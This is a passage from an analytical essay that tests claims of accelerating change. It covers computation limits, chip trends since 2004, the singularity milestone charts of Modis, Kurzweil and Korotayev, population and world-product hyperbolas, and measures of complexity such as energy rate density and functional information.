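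The move from brains to computers is a good test of Smart's belief that each new substrate computes with less of every resource. Kurzweil estimated in 2005 that a computer would need about 10¹⁶ calculations per second to do what a brain does. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so this comes to 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per joule. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025, can do about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ very simple operations per second on 575 watts, or 5.8 × 10¹² per joule. On these figures the brain is still almost 90 times as efficient, though the ratio could be badly wrong because nobody knows how many calculations a brain does. Computers are clearly faster than neurons, but it is not clear that they use less energy per calculation.

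Acceleration Studies Foundation's *What is the "Technological Singularity"?* (2004) made the narrower claim that every generation of computers had been smaller and more efficient than the last. This trend roughly holds within computing, but it doesn't explain why there should always be another way to shrink things.

### Metasystem transitions

Turchin set out his theory in *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977) and later developed it with Cliff Joslyn and Francis Heylighen, his fellow editors at the cybernetics website Principia Cybernetica Web. *The Metasystem Transition*, by Turchin and Joslyn on that site, defines the central idea. A metasystem transition joins copies of a system of any kind, perhaps with variations, into a larger system with a new mechanism that controls them. The larger system is called a metasystem.

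Their classic example is the joining of single cells into a many-celled organism. At first, the only control was whatever held the cells together. Later the cells specialised, and nerves and hormones came to coordinate them. Turchin described a similar series of control levels leading from animal movement to human society. Movement is control of position, a simple reflex is control of movement, and a complex reflex is control of simple ones. Learning by association controls reflexes, human thinking controls association, and culture controls thinking. Each level is defined by what it controls, so one can identify it without knowing what the system is made of.

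Computers have such levels too. A mechanical calculator does arithmetic when its user tells it to. In a stored-program computer, the program determines which arithmetic to do. Fortran, an early programming language, adds another level because a translator program generates the detailed program.

A new level of control also encourages growth in the level beneath it, according to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Branching Growth of the Penultimate Level*. Having more parts is of little use until something controls them. For example, a thousand extra conscripts add little to a crowd without officers, but a general with a chain of command can use them, and will then want specialists such as engineers and cooks.

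This is a plausible account of why complexity grows in bursts, but it doesn't explain why the bursts should come closer together. The definition sets no time between one transition and the next. The dates also depend on what one counts. Transitions have become very frequent since 1950 if operating systems, web browsers and every later layer of software are included, but there has been only one if the general-purpose computer alone counts. Even so, Principia Cybernetica Web's *Metasystem Transition Theory* presents all of history since the Big Bang as a sequence of transitions and extends it to get a first glimpse of the future. Extending the sequence might suggest what the next level would control, but not when it would arrive.

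### Is there a limit to computation?

Critics of exponential forecasts often mention rabbits in Australia, whose numbers multiplied until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil replied that an evolutionary process draws on the order it has already built up and the variety of its surroundings, and that both resources are almost unlimited. But neither supplies energy or matter, so even a chip designer with excellent tools still needs materials to build the chip and a way to keep it cool.

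The foundation went further in 2004, citing the physicist Rolf Landauer for the claim that computation has no minimum energy. Landauer's result is more specific, as Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever its old value was. The basic laws of physics never merge two different states into one, so the difference between the old values passes into the random motion of molecules, as heat. Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Ordinary computers erase information constantly. AND, for example, gives 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so a result of 0 doesn't reveal which input produced it.

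An operation that loses no information has no such minimum. NOT, for example, swaps 0 and 1, so repeating it restores the original. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any calculation using only reversible steps. It can work out the answer, copy it, and run backwards to clear its memory without erasing anything. The foundation was therefore right in principle. But a reversible computer needs extra memory and steps, and real machines make errors. Correcting an error means erasing information, which releases at least Landauer's minimum of heat each time. Lloyd concluded that any real computer will give off heat.

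Current machines are far from this limit. Each simple operation on the RTX 5090 uses about 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 60 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Without reversible computing, efficiency can double at most 26 more times, and in practice fewer, because one operation erases many bits. If efficiency doubled every two years, all 26 doublings would take 52 years.

Lloyd also calculated the limits of a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Quantum physics limits a machine with energy E to 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Turning the whole kilogram into energy gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, on about 10³¹ bits of memory. Splitting the work among more processors would not raise the total, because each would get a smaller share of the energy. This "ultimate laptop" would run at more than 500 million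 degrees, and removing its errors alone would take about as much power as the Sun emits. Lloyd thought that ordinary matter might allow about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

Kurzweil accepted that such limits exist but wrote that, according to his models, people would not approach them this century. The formula he fitted to his chart implies otherwise. It gives the calculations per second that $1,000 will buy as 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11). This passes 5.4 × 10⁵⁰, the speed of the ultimate laptop, around 2090. By 2100 it reaches about 2 × 10⁵⁸, so $1,000 would have to buy some 42,000 tonnes of matter computing at Lloyd's limit. Moore's law, an ordinary exponential, is much slower. Lloyd estimated that it would need 250 years to reach his limit, and he thought it very unlikely to last that long.

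Lloyd's results also bear on Smart's transcension hypothesis. In Centauri Dreams, Smart wrote that he expected compression to end in black-hole-like domains. Lloyd calculated that squeezing the one-kilogram computer into a black hole would not change its number of operations per second, because its energy would be the same, but would cut its memory from about 10³¹ bits to 4 × 10¹⁶. The computer would also evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Every part could exchange signals with every other in the time of a single operation, which would help with calculations in which each step depends on the last. But the extra compression would be a loss for work that computers can divide into many parts.

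### Chips since 2004

In 2004 the foundation expected circuits to stop shrinking around 2015. It thought designers would then turn to machines with many processors working in parallel, and it said graphics chips were already improving faster than Moore's law. This was a good forecast, since parallel graphics chips became the main hardware for AI. The foundation also suggested using a hafnium compound to stop current leaking through very small transistors, and Intel used a different hafnium compound for this in 2007.

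The foundation calculated that doubling every 18 months for another 15 years would give a 1,000-fold gain by 2019, but growth was slower. Nvidia's best graphics chip had 222 million transistors in 2004, and its leading chip of 2020 had 54 billion, a 244-fold increase. Blackwell, its main AI chip of 2025, has 208 billion, a nearly 1,000-fold gain in 21 years. Rubin, launched in January 2026, has 336 billion. The count has doubled about every two years since 2004, which is Moore's own pace, but partly because the chips have become much larger. Blackwell's two pieces of silicon have more than five times the total area of the 2004 chip. The number of transistors per square millimetre has doubled only about every three years.

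That rate has been falling. TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, began mass production of its "2-nanometre" chips in late 2025 and says their density is about 15 per cent higher than the previous generation's. With improvements of that size, density would take about five generations to double.

Chip speed stalled much earlier. Kurzweil thought transistors would keep getting faster as they shrank, so computing power would quadruple every two years. Intel's fastest desktop chip of 2004 ran at 3.8 billion cycles a second. AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X3D, from March 2025, peaks at 5.7 billion, only 1.5 times as fast. Engineers could no longer reduce the voltage in step with transistor size, so faster chips would have become too hot. Smart's term obscures this conflict between density and efficiency.

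Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps of carbon nanotubes, would take over. Manufacturers now build some memory chips with more than 300 layers, and they stack memory next to AI processors. But the layers are silicon, and processors still do most of their work in a single layer of transistors. No sixth substrate has replaced integrated circuits, the fifth, and most of the gains have come from using silicon differently, with more processors, larger chips and simpler arithmetic.

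The fairest test of Kurzweil's law is his preferred measure, calculations per dollar. He predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a brain around 2023. The RTX 5090 cost $1,999 at its launch in 2025, or about $1,100 in 2001 dollars. By Nvidia's most generous count, $1,000 in 2001 dollars then bought 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, about a third of Kurzweil's 2005 figure for the brain, which is close for a forecast made more than twenty years ahead.

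Computing power per dollar kept growing at about the rate of 2000, but the growth did not speed up as his formula predicted. The formula gives 2.5 × 10⁹ calculations per second for 2000, with a doubling time of about 14 months that should have fallen below 11 months by 2025. The actual increase to 3 × 10¹⁵ works out at one doubling every 15 months. Even that rate depends on counting operations on 4-bit numbers, which need much less hardware than operations on the 32-bit numbers that graphics chips have traditionally used. On 32-bit numbers, the average doubling time since 2000 is about 20 months. Engineers can halve the size of a 4-bit number only twice more before they reach a single bit.

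## Do the historical curves show a single accelerating process?

The record of calculations per dollar goes back only to about 1900. Smart and Kurzweil believed that change had been speeding up since long before that, but nobody has a measure that applies to bacteria, cave painters and chip factories alike. People who wanted to chart the whole of history therefore listed its major turning points and compared the intervals between them.

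### Making the milestone charts

Sagan designed his Cosmic Calendar for teaching and fitted no curve to it. Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a forecaster, wanted to fit one and began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics objected that the choice might be biased, so Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, combined thirteen lists containing 302 dates. His sources included the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History, the Nobel prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer and Sagan's calendar, which supplied 47 events. Modis sorted the dates into 28 clusters, which he called canonical milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet.

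To turn the dates into a quantity, he defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and he assumed that all his milestones were equally important. The complexity a milestone adds is then I/ΔT, where I is the importance shared by every milestone and ΔT is the gap that follows. A milestone followed by a 50-year gap adds twice as much complexity as one followed by a 100-year gap. Because this "complexity" is calculated only from the gap, it carries no further information about how complex anything is.

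Modis fitted two curves to these values, using each milestone's position in the list instead of its date. In the exponential fit, each gap is 47 per cent as long as the one before. Gaps that shrink like this add up to a finite total, so the curve is hyperbolic when plotted against the calendar. Counting from 1995, the next gaps are 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years, and infinitely many milestones fit in before about 2021. The other fit is an S-curve, whose growth rate rises to a peak around 1990 and then falls, with milestones moving further apart after the peak.

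In 2005, Kurzweil printed Modis's milestones next to his own chart, "Countdown to Singularity", which plots about twenty events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten. The points lie close to a straight line, with the gap between events shrinking from two billion years after the origin of life to 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Kurzweil did not fit a formula to this line or use it to date the singularity. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, his date of 2045 rests largely on an extrapolation of computer hardware and a guess at how much machine computation would greatly disrupt society.

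In Moscow, the physicist Alexander Panov had meanwhile compiled 20 "biospheric revolutions", starting with the origin of life. Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run history mathematically, fitted curves to both men's lists in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025). He plotted the number of milestones per year, which is one divided by the gap in years between milestones. Both lists gave a hyperbola in which this rate is about 2 divided by the number of years left before the singularity. Such a curve gives one milestone per century when 200 years are left, and one per billion years when two billion are left. Korotayev also noticed that Kurzweil had called his own curve exponential when it was hyperbolic. On Modis's milestones, an exponential explains 28 per cent of the variation in the rate and a hyperbola explains 99.9 per cent.

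| Chart | Events | Fitted curve | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagan, 1977 | 47 | None | None |
| Modis, 2002, exponential | 28 | Each gap 0.47 times the last | Infinite rate about 2021 |
| Modis, 2002, S-curve | 28 | Bell centred on milestone 27.89 | Peak about 1990 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | About 20 | None | None from the chart |
| Korotayev, Modis's list | 27 | 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003 | 2029 |
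| Korotayev, Panov's list | 20 | 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01 | 2027 |

### Speeding up or slowing down?

Kurzweil and Modis drew opposite conclusions from the same dates. Modis preferred the S-curve because it fitted better, with a confidence level of 70 per cent against 30 per cent for the exponential. Each figure is the chance of seeing at least as much scatter as he saw if that curve were correct. Statisticians usually reject a curve only when that chance falls below about 5 per cent, so his data were compatible with both. The two curves separate only at the last few milestones. Modis often had just one date for each of these, so he couldn't estimate its error from the spread between sources and used an average error instead.

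Modis also inferred from his S-curve that the universe is about halfway through its lifetime. This is awkward because the universe is less than 14 billion years old, and astronomers expect the smallest stars to burn for trillions of years.

Later events provide a rough test of the two curves. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, pointed out that the exponential fit implied new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and he counted none. The S-curve implied the next two in 2033 and 2078. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, instead uses a shorter list of 14 human milestones, starting with the control of fire and ending with a cluster of AI, big data and social media that he dates to 2023. That cluster comes 28 years after his date for the Internet. The exponential fit had implied a gap of 13 years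 and the S-curve one of 38, so the S-curve came closer. But if the smartphone were counted as a milestone and dated to 2007, the exponential forecast would have been almost exactly right.

Modis still thinks that change is near its peak, and he expects the next milestone around 2050. The last four gaps in his list are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The main evidence for a slowdown is therefore that two neighbouring gaps are equal and the next is more than half as long, and a slightly different date for the Internet would alter both comparisons. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that nobody can calculate a milestone's complexity until the following milestone has a date, so AI is not yet a data point. Modis's forecast that AI will add more complexity than the Internet therefore means only that the next milestone will follow AI in slightly less than 28 years.

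### A chart drawn in 1800

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, thought that charts like Kurzweil's would put the singularity in the present whenever anyone drew them. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, he imagined Benjamin Franklin drawing the same graph in 1800 and concluding that the singularity was happening then. (Franklin died in 1790, but the point stands.)

For example, suppose that people find recent events more notable than distant ones, and that someone compiling a list in 2000 picks one event for each halving of the time before the present. The list has events from 6,400, 3,200, 1,600, 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years earlier. Each gap between consecutive events is half the age of the older event, so the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes.

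Someone in 1800 with the same habit would list different events, the latest from 1750 and the one before it from 1700, but the ages and gaps would be identical, and so would the line. In Korotayev's form, the first list gives a rate of 2/(2000 − t) and the second gives 2/(1800 − t). Each compiler finds a hyperbola that becomes infinite in the year they made their list.

A list of notable events can seem to show acceleration even if the events happened at a constant rate throughout history. If people's attention to an event is inversely proportional to its age, a compiler would list as many events from between 100 and 200 years ago as from between one and two billion years ago.

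The published charts look like this. Korotayev's two numerators, 2.054 and 1.886, are close to the 2 that comes from picking one event per halving. Modis grouped his 302 dates into time intervals that widen logarithmically into the past, and he chose the intervals so that each would hold one cluster.

Only the last few events influence the date at which Korotayev's fits become infinite, because moving the singularity from 2000 to 2029 changes the time left after the invention of agriculture by about 0.3 per cent. His dates of 2027 and 2029 therefore give him little support, even though they are later than the lists, which date from around 2000. Korotayev (2017), in *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, gives a singularity date of 2004 for a series named after Panov and the historian Igor Diakonov.

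The very close fits are also weaker evidence than they seem. Modis's milestones span more than eight powers of ten in time, and over that range even a rough fit looks close. If every gap were wrong by a factor of two, some too long and some too short, the hyperbola would still explain about 98 per cent of the variation.

The biologist P. Z. Myers objected to the choice of evolutionary branch. Kurzweil's chart includes mammals, primates and humans as innovations, and Myers pointed out that the ancestors of cows passed through similar divisions. A chart for cows might run from mammals to hoofed mammals, the cattle family and domestic cattle, and its gaps would shrink too, because biologists name finer and finer groups as they approach any living species. Modis's list even includes the first orang-utan among the 28 greatest events since the Big Bang. Myers's objection is strong against the biological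 half of the charts, but it doesn't affect the half that runs from farming to the Internet.

### Do independent lists settle it?

Kurzweil had already responded to the charge of biased selection before Kelly wrote. In his 2005 book he plotted fifteen lists of events together, found the same trend in all of them, and concluded that the line did not depend on his own choice of events. This is a good response to the suspicion that he picked events to suit his theory, but it doesn't resolve Kelly's objection, because fifteen people who all lived in the twentieth century could share a habit of giving more space to recent times.

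The fifteen lists were not fully independent either. Two are Modis's own, and he also assigned the dates to the milestones Boyer supplied. Of the twelve lists Modis gathered from other people, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century. Modis thought its calendar format had distorted it, because Sagan seemed to him to be filling in each month, and later each second, with something that happened in it. The most recent part of the line, which matters most for any forecast, therefore comes largely from Modis.

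Panov's list is better evidence. Korotayev compared Panov's references with Modis's and found no source in common. Only the origin of life appears in both lists with more or less the same name and date. For the period from 400 million to 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and few of them match. But Panov and Modis were working within about a year of each other, and Kelly's argument implies that people working at about the same time would get similar curves even from quite different events.

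Other compilers have found different spacings. An introduction to a special issue of the Journal of Big History (2024) describes one sequence whose stages shorten by a factor of about 4.67 and another with a factor of about 15. The editors concluded that the field needs more precise criteria for choosing stages. A compiler with stricter criteria will list fewer events and get a larger factor, but the stages will still shorten toward the present.

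Kurzweil's direct reply to Kelly, *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), dealt with a narrower point. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended the line on the "Countdown" chart to the present day and asked, in Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), why the singularity wasn't already imminent. Kurzweil called the extension invalid, and he was right. The horizontal axis measures time before the present on a logarithmic scale, which never reaches zero. Extending the line towards the present therefore shrinks the gaps to weeks, then hours, whatever the present date is.

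He added that the charts were only meant to show "that there has been acceleration". If so, Drum's extension doesn't count against them, but they also can't be used to predict when the singularity will come. The imaginary list from 1800 is still a problem, because it shows that a straight line can appear without any acceleration. Lists drawn up in different centuries would be a better test, and a quantity that people can count without deciding what is important would be better still.

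### Population and the singularity of 2026

World population is such a quantity. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an article in *Science* titled *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They found that the estimates for the previous two thousand years closely followed

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The formula becomes infinite on the date in the title. That day has passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive.

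| Start of year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate for that year (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

Kelly's objection is much weaker here. Estimates of ancient populations are uncertain, but historians don't choose which people to count. Human population growth did accelerate for a long time. The formula implies that the population was growing by about 0.05 per cent a year at the start of the first century, 0.4 per cent in 1800 and 1.5 per cent in 1960.

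A plausible explanation is that more people make more inventions, and better farming and tools let the same land feed more people. If most families live close to subsistence, the extra food soon supports a larger population, which makes more inventions. The percentage growth rate then rises with the population, so the population follows a hyperbola.

The population growth rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s. Korotayev dates the departure from the hyperbola to the early 1970s, when the rate was falling but, under the formula, should have kept rising, to 3.7 per cent by 2000. The break is harder to see in the table's population totals, which had been running ahead of the formula and did not fall behind it until the 1990s, about twenty years later.

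Population growth fell below the hyperbolic curve because parents chose to have fewer children as countries grew richer and fewer children died. Unlike the rabbits and bacteria in the earlier examples, people had not run out of food. Women had about five children each on average in the 1960s and have a little over two now. Extra output stopped leading to extra people, so the feedback behind the hyperbola failed long before any physical limit on population took effect, and a forecaster who looked only for such limits would have missed the change.

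Korotayev was struck that the curves fitted to population, Panov's list and Modis's list all gave dates between 2027 and 2029, though he thought much of the match was coincidence. He believes that the milestones and the population figures describe one planetary process, but he doesn't expect the rate of change to rise sharply around 2029. He thinks the hyperbola marks the end of a long period of acceleration, and that the slowdown began decades before the fitted date. His view is therefore closer to Modis's than to Kurzweil's, though he trusts the curve as a description of the past more than either critic of the charts would.

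### Growth in steps

Since population no longer keeps pace with what people can produce, economists look at world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world product going back two million years. His best-fitting hyperbola had an average error of 10 per cent and became infinite in 2004. The error was less than 2 per cent when he fitted a series of exponential "growth modes", in which the growth rate stays steady for a long time and then jumps much higher.

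| Growth mode | Doubling time of world product | When the mode began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The last row needs explanation. World product was actually doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. His preferred model treats industry as a sector that grows faster than the rest of the economy and slowly takes it over, so total growth should have sped up as the takeover continued. Instead, it slowed from around 5 per cent a year in the 1960s to around 3 per cent a year since 2000, a doubling time of about 23 years.

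Hanson also considered another jump like the earlier ones, in which growth became roughly 150 to 250 times faster. World product would then double every one to two weeks. He thought such a change might come within the next century. Another of his models, a sum of four exponentials, fits almost as well and gives a next doubling time of 18 days to four years. There have been too few past jumps to tell which model is closer to the truth.

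Hanson also had only two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC, about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. For later periods he used figures from the economist Brad De Long, who had estimated ancient world product largely from population. For most of history, then, the world product series is largely derived from population and can't serve as independent support for the population series.

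David Roodman returned to the smooth curve in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He fitted world product since 10,000 BC with a model in which growth feeds on itself but random shocks, such as plagues and inventions, can push the economy off course. The model's median date for infinite output was 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the economy may be unstable over the long run, not as a literal forecast, and when he added natural resources that people can use up, the model could also produce a collapse. Including random shocks better reflects the forecast's uncertainty, but it doesn't restore the feedback that broke in the 1970s, so something else has to take the place of extra people for growth to keep accelerating.

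In more recent models of explosive growth, usually defined as 30 per cent a year or more, that something is AI. In outline, firms in GATE, a model that Epoch AI published in 2025, buy computing power, which lets AI take over more tasks. Output rises, and firms use part of the increase to buy more computing power. Machines that could replace workers would close the old loop again, and it would run faster because a company can build data centres much faster than parents can raise children.

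Such forecasts depend on how much of the economy machines can take over and what happens to the work that remains, not on a curve through the past. If people must still do a tenth of the work, and machines make the rest instantaneous, each person can produce at most ten times as much as before. That would be an enormous change, but growth would then slow down again. A modeller who assumes that machines can eventually do everything gets a very different result, and data on farming or the steam engine cannot show which assumption is right.

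### One technology or the whole of history

The best evidence of acceleration comes from single measurable quantities, such as the computing power that a dollar buys. People who disagree about which computers were important can still agree on their speed and price. The doubling time of computing power per dollar fell between 1910 and 2000, though it has not kept falling since. Kurzweil's claim that technological change had been exponential "since the advent of evolution on Earth" goes much further, and the century of data on calculating machines has no bearing on it.

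Fast progress in one technology need not mean faster change in ordinary life. A woman born in the 1880s who died in the 1960s saw cars, aircraft, electric light in homes, nuclear power, computers, most vaccines and all the early antibiotics arrive. Child mortality in industrial countries fell by about 80 per cent in her lifetime. Someone compiling a list of milestones who cared most about health would probably include more from those eighty years than from the sixty that followed.

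To link the epochs, Kurzweil compared the growth of brains with that of computers. He wrote that the most advanced mammals had added about one cubic inch of brain matter every hundred thousand years, while people were doubling the capacity of computers roughly every year. Computers are clearly improving faster, but brain volume and computing capacity are different quantities, and a single rate for each does not show that either was speeding up.

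Hanson's doubling times have the same gap. He put the growth of animal brains, with a doubling time of 34 million years, before his three economic modes, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. The first figure is for the size of the largest brains and the others are for world product, so the shortening times do not by themselves show a single process getting faster. Hanson warned that the brain figure was not directly comparable. Modis also found that his overall curve could be broken down into seven smaller processes, each with its own S-curve. Separate processes could produce the same overall shape if the later ones happened to be faster. Distinguishing them from a single process would require following one quantity across a boundary, such as the one between genes and culture, and showing that the same growth continued beyond it.

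## Can stars, cells, cultures and machines be placed on one scale of complexity?

Tracing a single process from stars to chips requires a quantity measurable in both. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, who wrote the opening chapter of Dick and Lupisella's volume, has proposed energy rate density, the energy that flows through a system per second and per gram. Without this flow, a star collapses and an animal starves, but too much of it destroys either one, so Chaisson expects each kind of system to have its own workable range. He prefers energy to information because physicists agree on how to define and measure energy.

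In *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems*, Chaisson (2015) divides the Sun's output of 4 × 10³³ ergs per second by its mass of 2 × 10³³ grams, which gives 2 ergs per second per gram. (An erg is a ten-millionth of a joule, so one watt per kilogram is 10,000 of these units.) A resting person of 70 kilograms uses about 100 watts, or 1.4 × 10⁴ units. The brain uses about 20 of those watts and weighs 1.4 kilograms, which gives 1.4 × 10⁵ units, about 70,000 times the Sun's figure.

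| System | Ergs per second per gram |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.1 |
| Sun | 2 |
| Average plant | 900 |
| Human body | 1.4 × 10⁴ |
| Human brain | 1.4 × 10⁵ |
| World society | 5 × 10⁵ |
| Car | 10⁶ |
| 60-watt light bulb | 2 × 10⁷ |
| F-35 fighter | 8.2 × 10⁷ |

All of these systems except the light bulb are Chaisson's examples. He plotted such values against the date when each kind of system first appeared, and the curve rises more and more steeply. In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, a chapter on the technological singularity, Chaisson (2012) concluded that energy rate density is what accelerates. If he is right, energy rate density is the single quantity that the milestone charts lacked.

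### The trouble with light bulbs

An old-fashioned 60-watt bulb weighs about 30 grams, so it uses 2,000 watts per kilogram. That is about 140 times the figure for the human brain, although the bulb is just a hot wire in a glass shell. An LED bulb gives the same light on about 9 watts. If it weighs 60 grams, it uses 150 watts per kilogram, about one-thirteenth of the old bulb's figure, although it contains a semiconductor and a circuit to drive it.

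Chaisson doesn't discuss light bulbs, but he answered similar objections in *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (2014). He defended the high values of vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers on the ground that machines do things bodies can't, and invited critics to try "cleaning a carpet with your brain". He accepted that a jet might be a hundred times more complex than a thinking mammal, and thought critics resisted this because they wanted people to be special. He is right that nobody should assume people are the most complex. But the fact that a brain can't light a room is hardly a reason to call a light bulb complex.

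Chaisson also expects outliers, since stars, species and gadgets all vary, and he asks readers to look at the general trend. This is a fair answer when two groups overlap a little, but light bulbs are not an isolated exception. Toasters, hair dryers and anything else designed to turn a lot of power into heat in a small space have the same problem. Living things have it too. In *Reexamining "Free Energy Rate Density" as a Complexity Metric*, the physician Solis (2023) found that Chaisson's own book gives a value of 10⁷ for a common soil bacterium and 10⁶ for *E. coli*, compared with 10⁵ for a person riding a bicycle.

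Chaisson's other defence is that he is measuring complexity, not intelligence. He then needs an independent idea of complexity to check the measure against. He describes complexity as intricacy and variety among interacting parts, but his working definition is either the information needed to describe a system or the energy rate density itself. Solis therefore calls the argument circular. He also points out that Chaisson counts all the energy a system uses, including what it wastes, so an inefficient system looks more complex than an efficient one. This makes the measure hard to reconcile with Smart's STEM compression, which is supposed to make systems both denser and more efficient.

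Some of the trend comes from choices about which mass to count. To get his figure for society, Chaisson divided the 19 trillion watts that people use by the mass of their bodies, leaving out buildings and roads. He compares this to leaving out the soil when weighing an ant colony, but he includes the metal when he weighs a car. Elhacham and colleagues estimated in 2020 that everything people have made and still use weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes. Dividing by that mass instead lowers society's figure from 5 × 10⁵ to about 170, which is below the figure for the average plant.

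Chaisson's figures for computers don't show much of a trend either. He gives 6.4 × 10⁴ for ENIAC, a room-sized machine of the 1940s, 3.2 × 10⁵ for the Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s and 2.8 × 10⁵ for a recent laptop. He suggests that this growth parallels Moore's law and may even be the reason for it. But the figure rises only a little over fourfold from ENIAC to the laptop, while doubling every two years for fifty years would multiply it by 33 million.

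Energy rate density is a good measure of how intensely a system uses energy. Living things use far more per gram than stars, and people in rich countries use far more each than hunter-gatherers did. Solis himself expects the measure to agree with most of the major steps that historians of the universe recognise. But it doesn't distinguish complicated systems from hot ones, and engines make up much of the curve's steep final section.

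### Why noise comes top

The obvious alternative is to measure complexity by information. Chaisson has a good argument against the crudest version, counting base pairs or genes, because it would rank lungfish and apples above people. A lungfish's genome has about 133 billion base pairs, compared with 3.2 billion in the human genome, and apples have about 57,000 genes, compared with around 22,300 in people.

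Algorithmic complexity is a more careful measure, which Andrey Kolmogorov and others defined in the 1960s as the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string of symbols. A million repetitions of "01" have a very low value, since a program of a few dozen characters can print them. A million coin tosses will almost certainly have a value close to a million bits, because the shortest way to describe them is to list them. So noise has the highest algorithmic complexity, whereas anyone comparing a gas with a mouse would want the mouse to score higher.

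No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If one could, a slightly longer program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is above a billion bits. That program would be much shorter than a billion bits, but by definition no program that short can print the string. In practice, researchers use file compression, which can only put an upper limit on a string's complexity.

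In 1988 Charles Bennett proposed logical depth as a way round the problem of noise. The logical depth of a string is the time a computer needs to produce it from its shortest program, or from one nearly as short. A record of coin tosses is shallow because the program only has to copy out a list, and "010101…" is shallow too. Bennett's deeper example is a table of the positions of the Moon and planets for every day of a century. It contains the same information as the equations of motion and the starting positions, but saves its owner the calculation.

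Depth fits the intuition that an organism is the product of a long history. Bennett also proved that a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow string into a deep one, so depth has to build up slowly. But finding a string's depth requires finding its shortest program, which nobody can do in general. Depth also doesn't measure usefulness, since a computer that spends a year on a pointless calculation may produce a very deep string.

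### Counting only what works

In 2003 the biologist Jack Szostak suggested measuring how rare it is for something to work. If a fraction F of a system's possible configurations perform some function at least as well as a chosen standard, the functional information is −log₂ F. It goes up by one bit every time the fraction halves, so if one configuration in a million works, the functional information is about 20 bits.

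Biochemists can sometimes measure the fraction. Keefe and Szostak reported in 2001 that roughly one in 10¹¹ random proteins of a certain length would bind ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy, which corresponds to about 37 bits. A random protein that binds nothing scores zero, however hard it is to describe, so this measure doesn't count noise as complexity.

Functional information depends heavily on the choice of function. A laptop has a great deal of it as a computer and almost none as a doorstop. It also depends on which configurations count as possible, and for a cell or a city nobody can list them, let alone test them. A molecule that sticks to another molecule and a sentence that makes sense could each have 20 bits of functional information. They would then be equally rare among their alternatives, but it isn't clear that they would be equally complex.

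Wong, Hazen and colleagues built a general "law of increasing functional information" on this idea in *On the Roles of Function and Selection in Evolving Systems* (2023). They predict that functional information will increase in any system that can take many configurations, some of which survive because of what they do. They count simply lasting, as a stable crystal does, and keeping a process going, as a living thing does, as functions. On this view, both minerals and stars evolve. Minerals went from about 20 kinds at the birth of the solar system to nearly 6,000 on Earth today, and stars turned hydrogen and helium into the heavier elements.

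One objection is that the law is close to being true by definition. Suppose one protein in a thousand binds ATP as well as the best in a test tube (10 bits), and selection then leaves proteins that only one in a million could match (20 bits). Functional information has increased, but this only restates that selection favoured better binding. A biologist would like to know when selection does this, and how fast. When fish colonise dark caves, for example, selection no longer favours good eyes, and the fish lose them over many generations. The law doesn't specify a rate, so even if it is true, it doesn't explain why anything should accelerate. Counting mere survival as a function also brings back the difficulty that Miłkowski found in Dennett's algorithms, since almost any object that lasts will qualify.

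Hazen and Wong tested the law on minerals in 2024. They estimated what fraction of all possible chemical formulas occurred as minerals at each of nine stages in the Earth's history, and found that functional information rose at every stage. This result is encouraging, but the test was not demanding, because each new element greatly increases the number of possible formulas, and the fraction that occur in nature would probably fall whatever the mechanism. The same study found that the Earth may be near the maximum for natural minerals, which would mean that functional information levels off in the law's best-measured example.

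### Counting the steps

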